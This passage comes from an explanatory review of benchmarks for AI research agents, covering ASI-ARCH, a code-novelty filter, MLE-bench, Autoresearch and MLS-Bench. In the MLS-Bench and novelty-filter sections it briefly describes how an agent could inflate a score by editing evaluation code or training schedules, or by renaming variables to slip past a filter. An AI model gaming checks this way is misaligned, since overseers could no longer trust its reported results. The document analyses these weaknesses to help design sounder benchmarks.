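The size of *S* does not depend on the length of the text, so each new word costs the same. The price is that old entries are never removed and begin to interfere with each other. DeltaNet, the human design from which ASI-ARCH starts, writes a correction instead:

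$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ is what the memory currently returns for the key, and β sets how far the layer moves that output toward the new value. The agents have far more freedom than in AIRA-Compose, but they start with working code for this mechanism and everything around it, along with a record of earlier attempts.

### The research loop

Each round starts with a component called the Researcher. It takes one of the ten best architectures so far as a parent, along with four others for reference, and writes a motivation for a change and the code for it. Xu and colleagues also built a library of some 150 entries summarizing about 100 papers on linear attention. When an experiment reveals a weakness, the system retrieves the three entries that best match it and passes them to the Researcher for a later attempt.

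The system then runs two checks before any training. One looks for programming mistakes, including code that lets the network see the words it should predict. The other checks novelty by comparing the new motivation with the five most similar ones in the system's history and asking a language model whether the idea is really different. This prevents the system from repeating itself, but it doesn't establish that an idea is new to the field, because the check doesn't cover published work.

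The Engineer then trains the network, and a debugging agent repairs the code if the run fails. An Analyzer compares the result with those of the parent and related designs, and stores its conclusions for later rounds. Each candidate receives a fitness score:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in benchmark accuracy, and σ is a curve that flattens out for large improvements. *J* is a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. DeltaNet is set at 5 out of 10 on the judge's scale, which converts to 0.44. If σ is the standard sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero, a candidate that only matches DeltaNet gets (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3 = 0.48. With full marks from the judge, the same candidate would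 get 0.67 without any measured improvement. A candidate also had to beat DeltaNet on measured results before it could advance, but the judge's score does affect which designs become parents.

Xu and colleagues guarded against leaks of future words. The system discards any network whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network has access to future words. For the larger models, a further test changes later words in a text and confirms that the network's internal values at earlier positions stay the same. These precautions are sensible, but the 10% rule would also discard a real improvement of that size.

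### From 1,773 experiments to five models

The first stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours to train 1,773 networks with 20 million parameters each. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both the measured results and the judge's score. Xu and colleagues scaled about 150 of them up to 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what they call state-of-the-art results in their own controlled comparison at that size. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters.

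The 105 models trained on a billion tokens (words or word fragments), only about three for each parameter, so "state of the art" here means the best in a short, standardized experiment. The designs are not all separate ideas, because the system produces new designs by modifying earlier ones. Among the 105, about 78% of those found after the first 900 experiments were modified from one of those 900 designs. The high success rate in the first stage, 76%, suggests that beating DeltaNet at that size was fairly easy for a language model given DeltaNet's code.

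The 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 15 billion tokens, are better evidence. The averages below are accuracies in percent over 14 tests, six of which the search did not use. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

| Network | Average, 14 tests | Gain over DeltaNet | Average, six new tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | – | 44.74 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | −0.58 | 44.28 | 16.84 |
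| Mamba2 | 51.38 | +0.34 | 44.61 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | +0.97 | 44.99 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79 | +0.75 | 45.40 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | +0.57 | 45.19 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | +0.44 | 44.63 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | +0.07 | 44.93 | 16.26 |

According to the abstract, the best architecture improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a leading human design, does. The ratio is correct, but the gains are only 0.97 and 0.34 percentage points. The ratio is also sensitive to a few answers on a single test. One of the 14 tests, a reading exam called QA4MRE, appears to have only 120 questions, because every score on it is a multiple of 1/120. Gated DeltaNet answered six fewer of them correctly than DeltaNet did. Those six questions change the overall average by 0.36 points, which is more than Mamba2's lead over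 DeltaNet.

Perplexity, a steadier measure, supports Xu and colleagues. All five new designs have lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the three human designs, though HierGateNet beats Mamba2 by only 0.01. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity is 7% lower than DeltaNet's, while Mamba2's is 2% lower. On average, the five designs beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on the six that did not. The agents probably did find somewhat better networks, but the evidence for "three times" is weak.

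In measurements by Xu and colleagues, the five new networks trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. This is a real weakness, because people developed this type of attention to save computation. The comparison above gives every network the same amount of text. With the same amount of training time instead, DeltaNet could have trained on between a fifth and a half more text than the new designs, which might close part of the gap. The search rejected networks only when they trained at less than half of DeltaNet's speed, so the agents could use extra computation to improve accuracy.

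### Where the ideas came from

All five designs send information through several parallel paths and learn gates that set how much each path contributes. In earlier designs, the paths shared a fixed total, so raising one path's contribution lowered the others'. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, so a path for nearby words and a path for distant words can both be fully active at once. It also lets each attention head adjust how long the DeltaNet memory retains information. HierGateNet first chooses between local and global paths and then chooses within each group, with a minimum share for the important paths so that training can't switch them off.

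Gates, short convolutions and the delta rule are all published components. The agents' contribution is how the paths and gates fit together, which they had to specify and write as code. ASI-ARCH's rules therefore make it a design task, and its best results lie somewhere between a new mechanism and a new arrangement of old ones.

Xu and colleagues' own analysis supports the same conclusion. They had a language model classify each design idea as drawn from the paper library, drawn from earlier experiments, or original.

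| Origin of ideas | All 1,773 architectures | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

ASI-ARCH concludes that the best designs depend more on lessons from experiments, and that relying on established knowledge is desirable in such a specialized field. That is reasonable advice for building a good network, but the analysis doesn't fit easily with the claim of a shift to automated innovation, since fewer than 7% of the ideas in the best designs counted as original. The percentages are also rough, because a language model has to guess where each idea came from, and an idea counted as experience may have entered the system from a paper many rounds earlier.

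One experiment tests whether the agents learned anything general. The system summarized its 105 best designs as a set of rules and applied them to three other efficient architectures at 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA is closely related to DeltaNet and had the lowest starting score. Its improved score of 47.60 was still just below those of the unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2. The rules about gates and paths therefore seem useful for close relatives of DeltaNet, but it is hard to conclude more from the small gains for the other two.

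### How much the loop contributed

Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code with a language model. Each used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced an acceptable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-ARCH's best training loss was 6.4% lower than DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9% lower.

Part of that advantage comes from having more working networks to choose from, since the best ASI-ARCH result came from about 45 and the best OpenEvolve result from about ten. Getting more working designs from the same language model is a real benefit of the scaffold, but the comparison can't separate the effect of better ideas from that of more reliable code. The equivalent of random search would be to have the same model propose changes to DeltaNet without any feedback, pass them through the same checks, and keep the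 best of the same number of working networks.

Xu and colleagues also replaced their paper library with one that GPT-5.5 compiled by searching the literature. The best score after 120 results was 2.55, compared with 2.52 for the human-prepared library. A repeat run of the full system reached 2.43, so the difference between the libraries is smaller than the difference between runs. If the result holds up, people do not need to select the background reading. Xu and colleagues still chose DeltaNet, the tests and the fitness score.

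### A text filter for novelty

ASI-ARCH measures novelty by comparing descriptions of ideas. *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) compares code instead. Over 22 cycles, a small language model wrote neural networks for classifying images, and each network that ran was trained for one pass through the data. Those that reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and passed a novelty filter became training examples for the language model, adding 455 "unique" architectures to its training set.

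The average accuracy of the model's working networks rose from 28% to 49%, and the share of them that cleared the 40% threshold rose from 2% to 93%. That threshold is low, however. Khalid and colleagues note that simple convolutional networks typically reach 35% to 45% under the same conditions, and they do not claim to have beaten human designs. The share of generated networks that ran was 44% in the first cycle and 42% in the last, although it was higher in between.

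The filter splits each program into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets, and collects every run of ten consecutive tokens. For two programs with the sets *A* and *B*, the similarity is the share of runs that they have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A program fails if its estimated similarity to any earlier one in the comparison set exceeds 0.90. Suppose a program has 1,000 different runs and someone changes one token. At most ten runs contain that token, so the two versions share 990 runs out of 1,010, and the similarity is 0.98. With six changes spread across the file, they share 940 out of 1,060, and the similarity drops to 0.89. If the tokens keep the original variable names, renaming a variable that appears in six such places would let an identical network pass as unique.

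One of the four networks that Khalid and colleagues describe in detail passed the filter even though it has the basic structure of ResNet, an image network from 2015 whose main idea is the skip connection. They see this as evidence that the model can rederive known patterns instead of copying them. But the model had surely seen many residual networks in its original training, and the collection used to adapt it also contained some. The filter shows only that the model did not reproduce one of those programs almost word for word.

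The filter still helps keep a system from training on its own repetitions. Without it, the number of distinct architectures entering the training set fell from 455 to 220. But the filter can also make the opposite mistake and reject a network that works quite differently from its neighbor. Replacing one addition with a multiplication can change what a network computes at every layer, yet in the example above the similarity would be 0.98. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that comparing the networks' computation graphs would be a better test.

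## Free editing for a better score: MLE-bench and Autoresearch

Some benchmarks let the agent write any code and score only the result. The agent could invent a new method, but it can score just as well by choosing a good published model and training it carefully. Two widely used examples are MLE-bench, in which the agent builds a complete solution to a data science problem, and Autoresearch, in which it edits one training script for a small language model.

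### Medals from old competitions

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (October 2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. According to *AutoMLGen* (2025), engineers picked the competitions by hand from 586 candidates. The competitions cover images, text, signals and tables of data. The agent gets the original problem description and the data, and normally has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It has to prepare the data, choose and train a model, and fix its bugs without help.

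A grading program then compares the agent's score with the competition's private leaderboard, as if the agent had competed. The rank needed for a medal depends on the number of teams. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 10% get gold. With 250 or more, gold goes to the top ten plus 0.2% of the field, or 14 teams out of 2,000. The main score is the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal.

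The difficulty of winning a medal varies widely between competitions. *MLZero* (2025) lists the thresholds for some of them. In one about detecting abusive comments, where a perfect score is 1, the median contestant scored 0.9808, bronze requires 0.9864 and gold requires 0.9874, so a little more tuning can make the difference between bronze and gold. In another, about spotting cactuses in aerial photographs, the thresholds for gold, silver and bronze are all 1.0000, so a single error that shows in the score can lose the medal. In a third, about dog breeds, lower scores are better, and bronze requires 0.0460, while the median was 0.4721.

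Many of the competitions are years old, and contestants often publish their methods afterward. A plagiarism check can catch copied code, but an agent may also remember a winning method and write its own code for it, as a sensible contestant would. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that MLE-bench emphasizes data pipelines, running experiments and submission format, and that this may shift attention away from understanding machine learning. The criticism is fair if people read MLE-bench as a test of research, although OpenAI presented it as a test of engineering.

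### From 17% to 65%

Medal rates have risen quickly. *Operand Quant* (2025) reports that the best agent on the September 2025 leaderboard earned a medal in 39.6% of its attempts. In June 2026, *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 65.3% in half the usual time. The table gives medal rates, in percent, for low-, medium- and high-complexity competitions and for all 75 together.

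| Agent | Language model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| Operand Quant | – | 24 | 63.6 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 39.6 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 63.1 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 65.3 |

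MLEvolve earned a gold medal in 34.7% of attempts and beat the median human contestant in 76%. It leads AIBuildAI by about two points, but the two systems use different language models, so the result doesn't show which scaffold is better.

Better language models probably account for much of the rise since 2024. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) used AIDE, an early scaffold with a greedy search, as a baseline on the 22 low-complexity competitions. AIDE earned 13 medals (59%), up from 35.9% with o1-preview, and the paper's new scaffold earned 16 (73%). Rerunning AIDE, presumably with a much newer model, therefore raised the score more than replacing it did. This comparison is rough because AIDE's settings may also have changed.

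*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a result from August 2026 of at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, counting the best of several runs of each competition. The usual medal rate averages over runs, so the 72% isn't comparable with MLEvolve's 65.3%.

### How MLEvolve wins medals

MLEvolve starts by drafting several solutions. Du and colleagues used open-source code and competition websites to compile a list of published models for each type of task, with brief advice on how to use them, and gave it to MLEvolve. Every later step changes an existing program, runs it and gives it a reward. A program that crashes gets −1, one that runs gets 1, and one that sets a new best score for its branch of the search gets 2.

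The system has to decide which branch deserves more time. Early in the run it mostly picks the branch *i* with the highest value of

$$Q_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N_i}}$$

where *Q*ᵢ is the branch's average reward, *N*ᵢ is the number of times the system has tried it, and *N* is the number of tries at the point where the branches split. The second term is large for branches with few tries. Suppose *N* is 20, one branch has an average reward of 1.5 after 15 tries, and another has 1.0 after three. With *c* = 1 the values are 1.95 and 2.01, so the weaker but less explored branch gets the next try. With *c* = 0.5 they are 1.73 and 1.50, and the stronger branch gets it. MLEvolve lowers *c* as the deadline approaches. It also switches more and more often to a simpler rule that picks from the best programs found anywhere.

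When a branch stops improving, the language model reviews the branch's recent attempts. Later in the run, the system also shows it strong solutions from other branches. If the whole search stops improving, the model combines ideas from several branches to start a new one. Du and colleagues compare this to Kaggle contestants who look at each other's shared solutions when they get stuck. The system also keeps a searchable record of what worked and what failed, and it can edit a few lines of a working program instead of rewriting all of it.

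Du and colleagues removed these features one at a time on the 22 low-complexity competitions. The full system earned 18 medals. It earned 15 without the modified search, 15 without the memory, and 16 when it had to write each program in one go. The memory includes both the list of published models and the record of attempts, so removing it doesn't show their separate effects. The differences of two or three medals are small and apparently come from one run of each version. The share of human contestants that the system beat is steadier evidence because it counts every competition. That share fell from 88% for the full system to between 80% and 84% with a feature removed.

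The paper describes a search that starts from good published models, makes many changes and reuses the ones that work, though its title refers to the "discovery" of machine learning algorithms. The search earns a medal in about two-thirds of attempts.

### Weaknesses of the medal rate

The medal rate is also a coarse measure of engineering skill. Of the 17 benchmark tasks that *MLE-World* (2026) used, 12 never produced a gold medal and nine never produced any medal. One task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of the golds. As a result, one method had a gold rate 9.8 points higher than another, although its average percentile among human contestants was 4.4 points lower. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the percentile and gives medal rates only for comparison.

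Extra time helps much more in some competitions than in others. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports the percentile its agent reached after 3, 12, 24 and 72 hours. In a competition to read chemical structures from images, the agent rose from the 16th percentile after three hours to the 81st after 12 and the 94th after 72. In one to predict what customers of a clothing chain would buy, it rose only from the 29th to the 34th over the same period. An agent that stalls like this may need a better idea, but in a medal rate it would count the same as an agent that narrowly missed bronze.

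Developers can also fit a system to the benchmark. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports that its developers could see the grades between versions and that the grades influenced the next changes. The paper therefore describes its medal count as a record of the whole campaign, not an estimate of how often a finished agent would succeed.

MLGym, a benchmark from 2025, is a little closer to research because the agent starts from a working baseline and has to improve it. MLGym's 13 tasks range from image classification and language modeling to logic puzzles and game theory, according to *ML-AutoResearch* (2026). The scores measure whether the agent beats the baseline and how good its submissions are along the way. An agent that finds a better learning rate can get the same score as one that writes a better algorithm. Researchers have investigated this difference for Autoresearch by giving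 the same problem to a conventional program that can only tune settings.

### One script and five minutes

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, published Autoresearch in 2026. It reduces nanochat, his project for training small language models, to about 630 lines that run on one GPU and train a model with about 50 million parameters. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* describes three important files, which are program.md, where a person writes instructions for the agent, train.py, which the agent edits, and prepare.py, which stays fixed.

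The task sheet in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lets the agent change the model's architecture and size, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), the initial weights, the batch size and the details of the training loop. The agent may not change the data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the evaluation code or the time limit, or install new software. Each training run lasts five minutes.

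The score is the validation error in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} -\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token of the validation text, and *B* is the length of the text in bytes. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score zero. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score independent of how a tokenizer splits the text.

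One improvement cycle might go like this, with invented results. The agent reads the files and sees that the script processes a batch of 524,288 tokens before each adjustment of the weights. If the GPU gets through 400 million tokens in five minutes, the script adjusts the weights about 760 times. The agent guesses that more frequent adjustments would help, even if each one is less precise, so it halves the batch to get about 1,530. When it runs the script, the error falls from 0.991 to 0.988. The agent saves the change and builds on it in the next cycle. If the error had risen, the agent would have gone back to the previous version. At five minutes a run, it can complete up to 12 cycles an hour, or nearly a hundred in a night.

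The five-minute time limit affects which ideas succeed. A new layer that improves the model more per token but runs at half the speed processes only half as much text, so it can easily score worse than a standard layer. The limit also means that a faster GPU produces a better score from the same script, which complicates comparisons between laboratories.

Some of the accepted changes may have scored better only by chance. If repeated runs of an unchanged script varied with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best of 100 useless changes would look about 0.0025 better than the original on average. Rerunning the winning script with new random seeds and scoring it on text the search never used would show how much of the gain is real.

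### The published scores

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 trials on one H100 GPU. The original script scored about 0.991 in the paper's own experiments, which used the slightly newer H200 with a cap on memory.

AIRA-Design, which also had agents write encoders for Long Range Arena, includes Autoresearch as a second test. Pepe and colleagues report a best score of 0.968, lower than the published minimum at the time. According to their abstract, Claude Opus 4.5 with a greedy scaffold achieved this score. It is a 2.3% improvement on Ferreira and colleagues' starting score of 0.991, though the starting score may have been different on Pepe and colleagues' hardware.

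The 0.968 is good evidence that an agent can improve a skilled person's training script. But it is the best result from a project with 20 agents, so a single attempt would probably do worse.

### The same script with conventional optimizers

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents that only adjust numbers inside a fixed architecture offer little that older optimization programs don't. Ferreira and colleagues tested such programs on the Autoresearch script. They automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from it, including the number of layers, the batch size, several learning rates and a choice among six patterns of short-range and full attention. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time with each of three random seeds.

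The best conventional method was TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator), which compares the settings of successful and unsuccessful trials and proposes values more typical of the successful ones. CMA-ES, another conventional method, draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it toward settings that gave good results. In other runs, a language model either proposed values for the 14 settings or rewrote the whole script.

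The table gives the average and standard deviation of the best scores from the three seeds, and the share of trials that ran out of GPU memory.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole script | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
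| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing the code narrows the gap to the conventional methods but does not close it. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6. Its average score is 0.0002 behind TPE's, but both methods' scores vary by about ten times as much between seeds, so the two are tied on this evidence. Opus also did slightly better than CMA-ES.

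A tie is still a poor result for the agent if the aim is to show invention. TPE can't write code, yet by choosing 14 values it did as well as Opus, which was allowed to change everything. A large part of the available improvement in this script therefore comes from tuning. If AIRA-Design's 0.968 started from the same 0.991, TPE's gain would be about three-fifths of AIRA-Design's. The rest could come from code changes that TPE could not make, a better scaffold, different hardware or more attempts.

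The conventional methods had some human help. Karpathy had written the important settings as named values that a program could extract, and Ferreira and colleagues chose the range for each one by hand. The language models worked without tools or access to papers, so an agent that can search the literature and test parts of its code might do better.

Restricting a language model to the 14 settings worked badly. Qwen3.5-27B made tiny changes from one trial to the next and did worse than random search. Two versions of another language-model method ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though one of them could see every earlier failure. With the fixed settings, the larger Qwen model had almost the same error as a version with 0.8 billion parameters (0.9904 against 0.9908). When the models could rewrite the script, the gap was wider (0.9814 against 0.9910).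 Free editing is therefore a better test of a language model's ability than a fixed list of settings, at least between these two models.

### What the accepted changes were

The best method in the comparison, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every set of values. In 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal and CMA-ES's internal state, and can replace the proposal with its own. In one successful replacement described by Ferreira and colleagues, CMA-ES had proposed full attention in every layer, batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and a learning rate of 0.208 for one group of weights. The language model changed the attention to short-range in every layer, rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, and raised the learning rate to 0.3.

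The learning rate and batch sizes are ordinary hyperparameters, although rounding to powers of two takes some knowledge of how GPUs work. Short-range attention is a known technique and was already on the list of six patterns. Centaur only sets the 14 values, so it could not have introduced a new mechanism. It still beat the average of every agent that could rewrite the script.

In the run with this example, the language model made 88 of the 275 trials and produced six of the 24 improvements. About 7% of its trials improved the score, compared with about 10% of those that CMA-ES chose alone. Its proposals may have helped indirectly, because CMA-ES learns from every result. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902.

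For agents that rewrite the script, someone would have to read each accepted change and run the script without it. A new optimizer, for example, might be a published method, and it might help only because the agent changed the learning rate at the same time. In his announcement, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, Karpathy describes the agent as finding better "settings" of the architecture, the optimizer and the hyperparameters. That word fits the changes in Centaur well, and finding better settings is a smaller claim than discovering new algorithms.

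### Beyond five minutes

Karpathy's project is useful for building better models only if the improvements carry over to longer training and larger networks. Some settings don't. In nanochat, the parent project, a batch of about half a million tokens suited a model with 12 layers, but models with 26 layers worked better with larger batches. An agent that tunes the batch size for five minutes of training may find a value that is wrong for a run of several hours. A more general change, such as a better way to set the initial weights, is more likely to carry over. The direct test is to train the original and improved scripts for the same, much longer time, retuning the learning rate for each.

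*Auto-Research Arena* (October 2026) tests a different kind of transfer. It gives agents nine goals for making language models more efficient, each with a minimum quality the model must keep. Discoveries made under one goal could serve as starting points for another, and a program that combined selected ideas improved the model's quality. Some of the agents' ideas are therefore useful outside the test that produced them. The paper says that it does not measure scientific novelty, and it warns against reading much into small differences because speed and memory measurements are noisy.

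## Improving one component under controls: MLS-Bench

An agent can score well on Autoresearch by tuning alone. In *MLS-Bench* (May 2026), Lyu, Yang and colleagues tried to build a test in which only a better method can improve the score. The benchmark has 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task the agent rewrites one component, such as an attention mechanism, a loss function or an optimizer, while nearly everything else in the program stays fixed.

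Some tasks are familiar problems. One is to write a more efficient attention mechanism for a language model, and DeltaNet, the starting point of ASI-ARCH, is among the methods to beat. Another is to write a search algorithm that finds good networks in NAS-Bench-201. Others concern robot control, weather forecasting, causal discovery and attacks on image classifiers. Running all the tasks takes about 705 hours on an H100 GPU, so Lyu and colleagues also selected 30 of them as MLS-Bench-Lite, which takes 99 hours.

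### Earlier benchmarks that asked for new methods

Lyu and colleagues compared their benchmark with 19 others and judged that three require the agent to create a new method, five do so partly or indirectly (including Autoresearch and MLGym), and 11 do not (including MLE-bench). Of the three, only MLR-Bench is about machine learning research in general. FrontierCS covers computer science problems, and SimpleTES covers scientific discovery. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes 201 tasks from workshops at machine learning conferences and uses language models to grade the resulting research against a rubric. Such graders can handle open-ended work, but it is hard to know how far to trust them.

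By the same count, none of the 19 benchmarks fully tests whether one method works in several settings, and four test this in part. Lyu and colleagues rated these competing benchmarks themselves and gave their own full marks on every criterion. Their list also omits MLRC-Bench, which is probably the closest predecessor.

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) turns seven machine learning research competitions into tasks for agents, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data and making an image model forget part of what it learned. Agents are scored mainly on how much of the gap between a baseline and the top human participant they close. The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model, closed 9.3% of it. If the baseline were 50% accurate and the top human 80%, that agent would reach about 52.8%. *MLRC-Bench* also reports that language models' ratings of how innovative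 a solution was did not match how well it performed, so a benchmark that relied on such ratings could reward ideas that don't work.

Google has long since replaced that Gemini model, so the 9.3% is weak evidence about current agents. MLS-Bench tests newer models on 20 times as many tasks and controls much more carefully what they can change.

### Closing the other routes to a better score

An agent that can edit too much code may raise its score by changing the evaluation or the training schedule, while one that can edit too little may be unable to write a good method. Lyu and colleagues' rule is to make the editable scope just wide enough for every strong known method on the problem. They then write each of these baselines inside the scope, check that it reproduces its published performance, and revise the task if it doesn't. The check can reveal a scope that is too narrow or a bug in the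 surrounding program that would put some methods at a disadvantage.

Within the scope, MLS-Bench separates settings that belong to the method from settings that all methods share. In a task about optimizers, the agent may change the learning-rate schedule because the schedule is part of the optimizer. The number of passes through the data and the batch size stay within protected ranges. Where the agent can alter the network, a program counts the network's trainable parameters and rejects any submission above a limit.

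Every task has at least three evaluation settings, which may use different datasets, environments or model sizes. When results vary a lot from run to run, Lyu and colleagues average over several random seeds. They also shrink some experiments to save computing power, provided that the smaller version ranks the baselines in their published order. This check is useful but not very strict. With three baselines, an experiment that ranked them at random would pass one time in six. The check also can't guarantee that the smaller experiment is a fair test of an unfamiliar method.

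Two precautions reduce the value of remembering published work. Agents have no web search in the main experiments, and they receive the code of the baselines, including the strongest known method that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, so copying that method should score no higher than the best baseline. This protection depends on how strong the baselines are. In one task on classifying graph nodes, the baselines are GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, all published by 2018. An agent that remembers a later paper could beat them without inventing anything.

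### One task from prompt to score

One of the simpler tasks uses TD-MPC2, a program that learns to control simulated robots. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state, and learns to predict how this state changes after each action. A normalization layer keeps the numbers in a stable range. The agent has to write a better layer, and may replace only one class, which is 28 lines long in the starting code.

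In the prompt, Lyu and colleagues tell the agent that it is a machine learning scientist and ask for a novel algorithm, such as a new loss function or a well-motivated way to combine components. They rule out tuning, larger networks, and baselines with cosmetic changes. The agent receives the task description, the relevant code with the editable lines marked, the baselines' code, and a table of the baselines' results. It has 20 actions, each an edit, an undo or a test, and can run at most three tests.

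The starting code contains SimNorm, TD-MPC2's usual normalization layer. SimNorm divides the latent state into groups of eight numbers and applies a softmax to each group. In a group of three, for example, the softmax would turn the values 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The other baselines are no normalization, RMSNorm, and the related L2 normalization, which rescales the whole state to a fixed length.

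Adding the same amount to every value in a group doesn't change the softmax, so SimNorm discards the group's average. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a layer that converts this average into a gate between 0 and 1 and multiplies the group's outputs by it, so the network can turn off groups it doesn't need. At the gate's initial setting, the values 2, 1 and 0 have a gate of 0.95 and become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09. SimNorm gives −4, −5 and −6 the same outputs as 2, 1 and 0, but the new layer gives them a gate of 0.05, so their outputs are close to zero.

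After editing the code, the agent runs a test that trains TD-MPC2 with the new layer and returns the rewards for making one simulated robot walk and another run. The agent can then revise its code and test it again. When it finishes, it submits whichever test result it prefers. A third problem, swinging up a pole attached to a cart, is hidden from the agent but counts toward the score.

Experts among the paper's authors read five agents' submissions to this task. They considered Gemini's ideas reasonably novel for the setting, but its layers did not consistently beat the baselines. Qwen 3.6 Plus blended L2 normalization with SimNorm and added learned weights. The experts found little new in this design, but it produced the clearest improvement of the five, which was on the running robot.

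### The scoring formula

Rewards, accuracies and error rates use different scales. Lyu and colleagues convert each one to a score on which the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. For a metric with a theoretical maximum, the formula is

$$s(x) = \left(\frac{x - x_{\text{floor}}}{x_{\text{bound}} - x_{\text{floor}}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log\left(\dfrac{x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{floor}}}{x_{\text{bound}} - x_{\text{floor}}}\right)}$$

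where *x* is the agent's result, *x*_floor and *x*_ref are the worst and best baselines, and *x*_bound is the maximum. Suppose that the worst baseline has an accuracy of 0.70, the best has 0.80 and the maximum is 1.0. The best baseline has covered a third of the distance from 0.70 to 1.0, so γ is log 0.5 / log(1/3), or 0.631. An agent with an accuracy of 0.85 has covered half the distance and scores 0.5^0.631, or 0.646. An accuracy of 0.75 would score 0.32, and 0.90 would score 0.77.

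Some metrics have no maximum. For these the formula is

$$s(x) = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x - x_{\text{floor}}}{\lambda}\right) - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{floor}}}{\log 3}$$

where σ is the standard sigmoid. If the baselines' rewards range from 200 to 400, a reward of 600 scores 0.80 and one of 800 scores 0.93. The curve flattens, so one enormous result can't dominate an average.

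A setting with several metrics gets their weighted average, with weights that people chose. Lyu and colleagues then combine the settings with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *K* setting scores and takes the *K*-th root:

$$S_{\text{task}} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} S_k\right)^{1/K}$$

Suppose a normalization layer scores 0.6 on the walking robot, 0.7 on the running robot and 0.05 on the hidden pole. The ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean is 0.28. If the layer only equaled the worst baseline on the pole, it would score 0 for the whole task. Excellent results in other settings therefore can't make up for failure in one.

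The rule is harsh when the baselines have similar scores. If they range from 0.79 to 0.80, an agent that reaches 0.79 is one percentage point behind the best known method but gets zero for that setting, and therefore for the whole task. Low averages on MLS-Bench can therefore include some results that came close to the best known method.

### Agents against the best human methods

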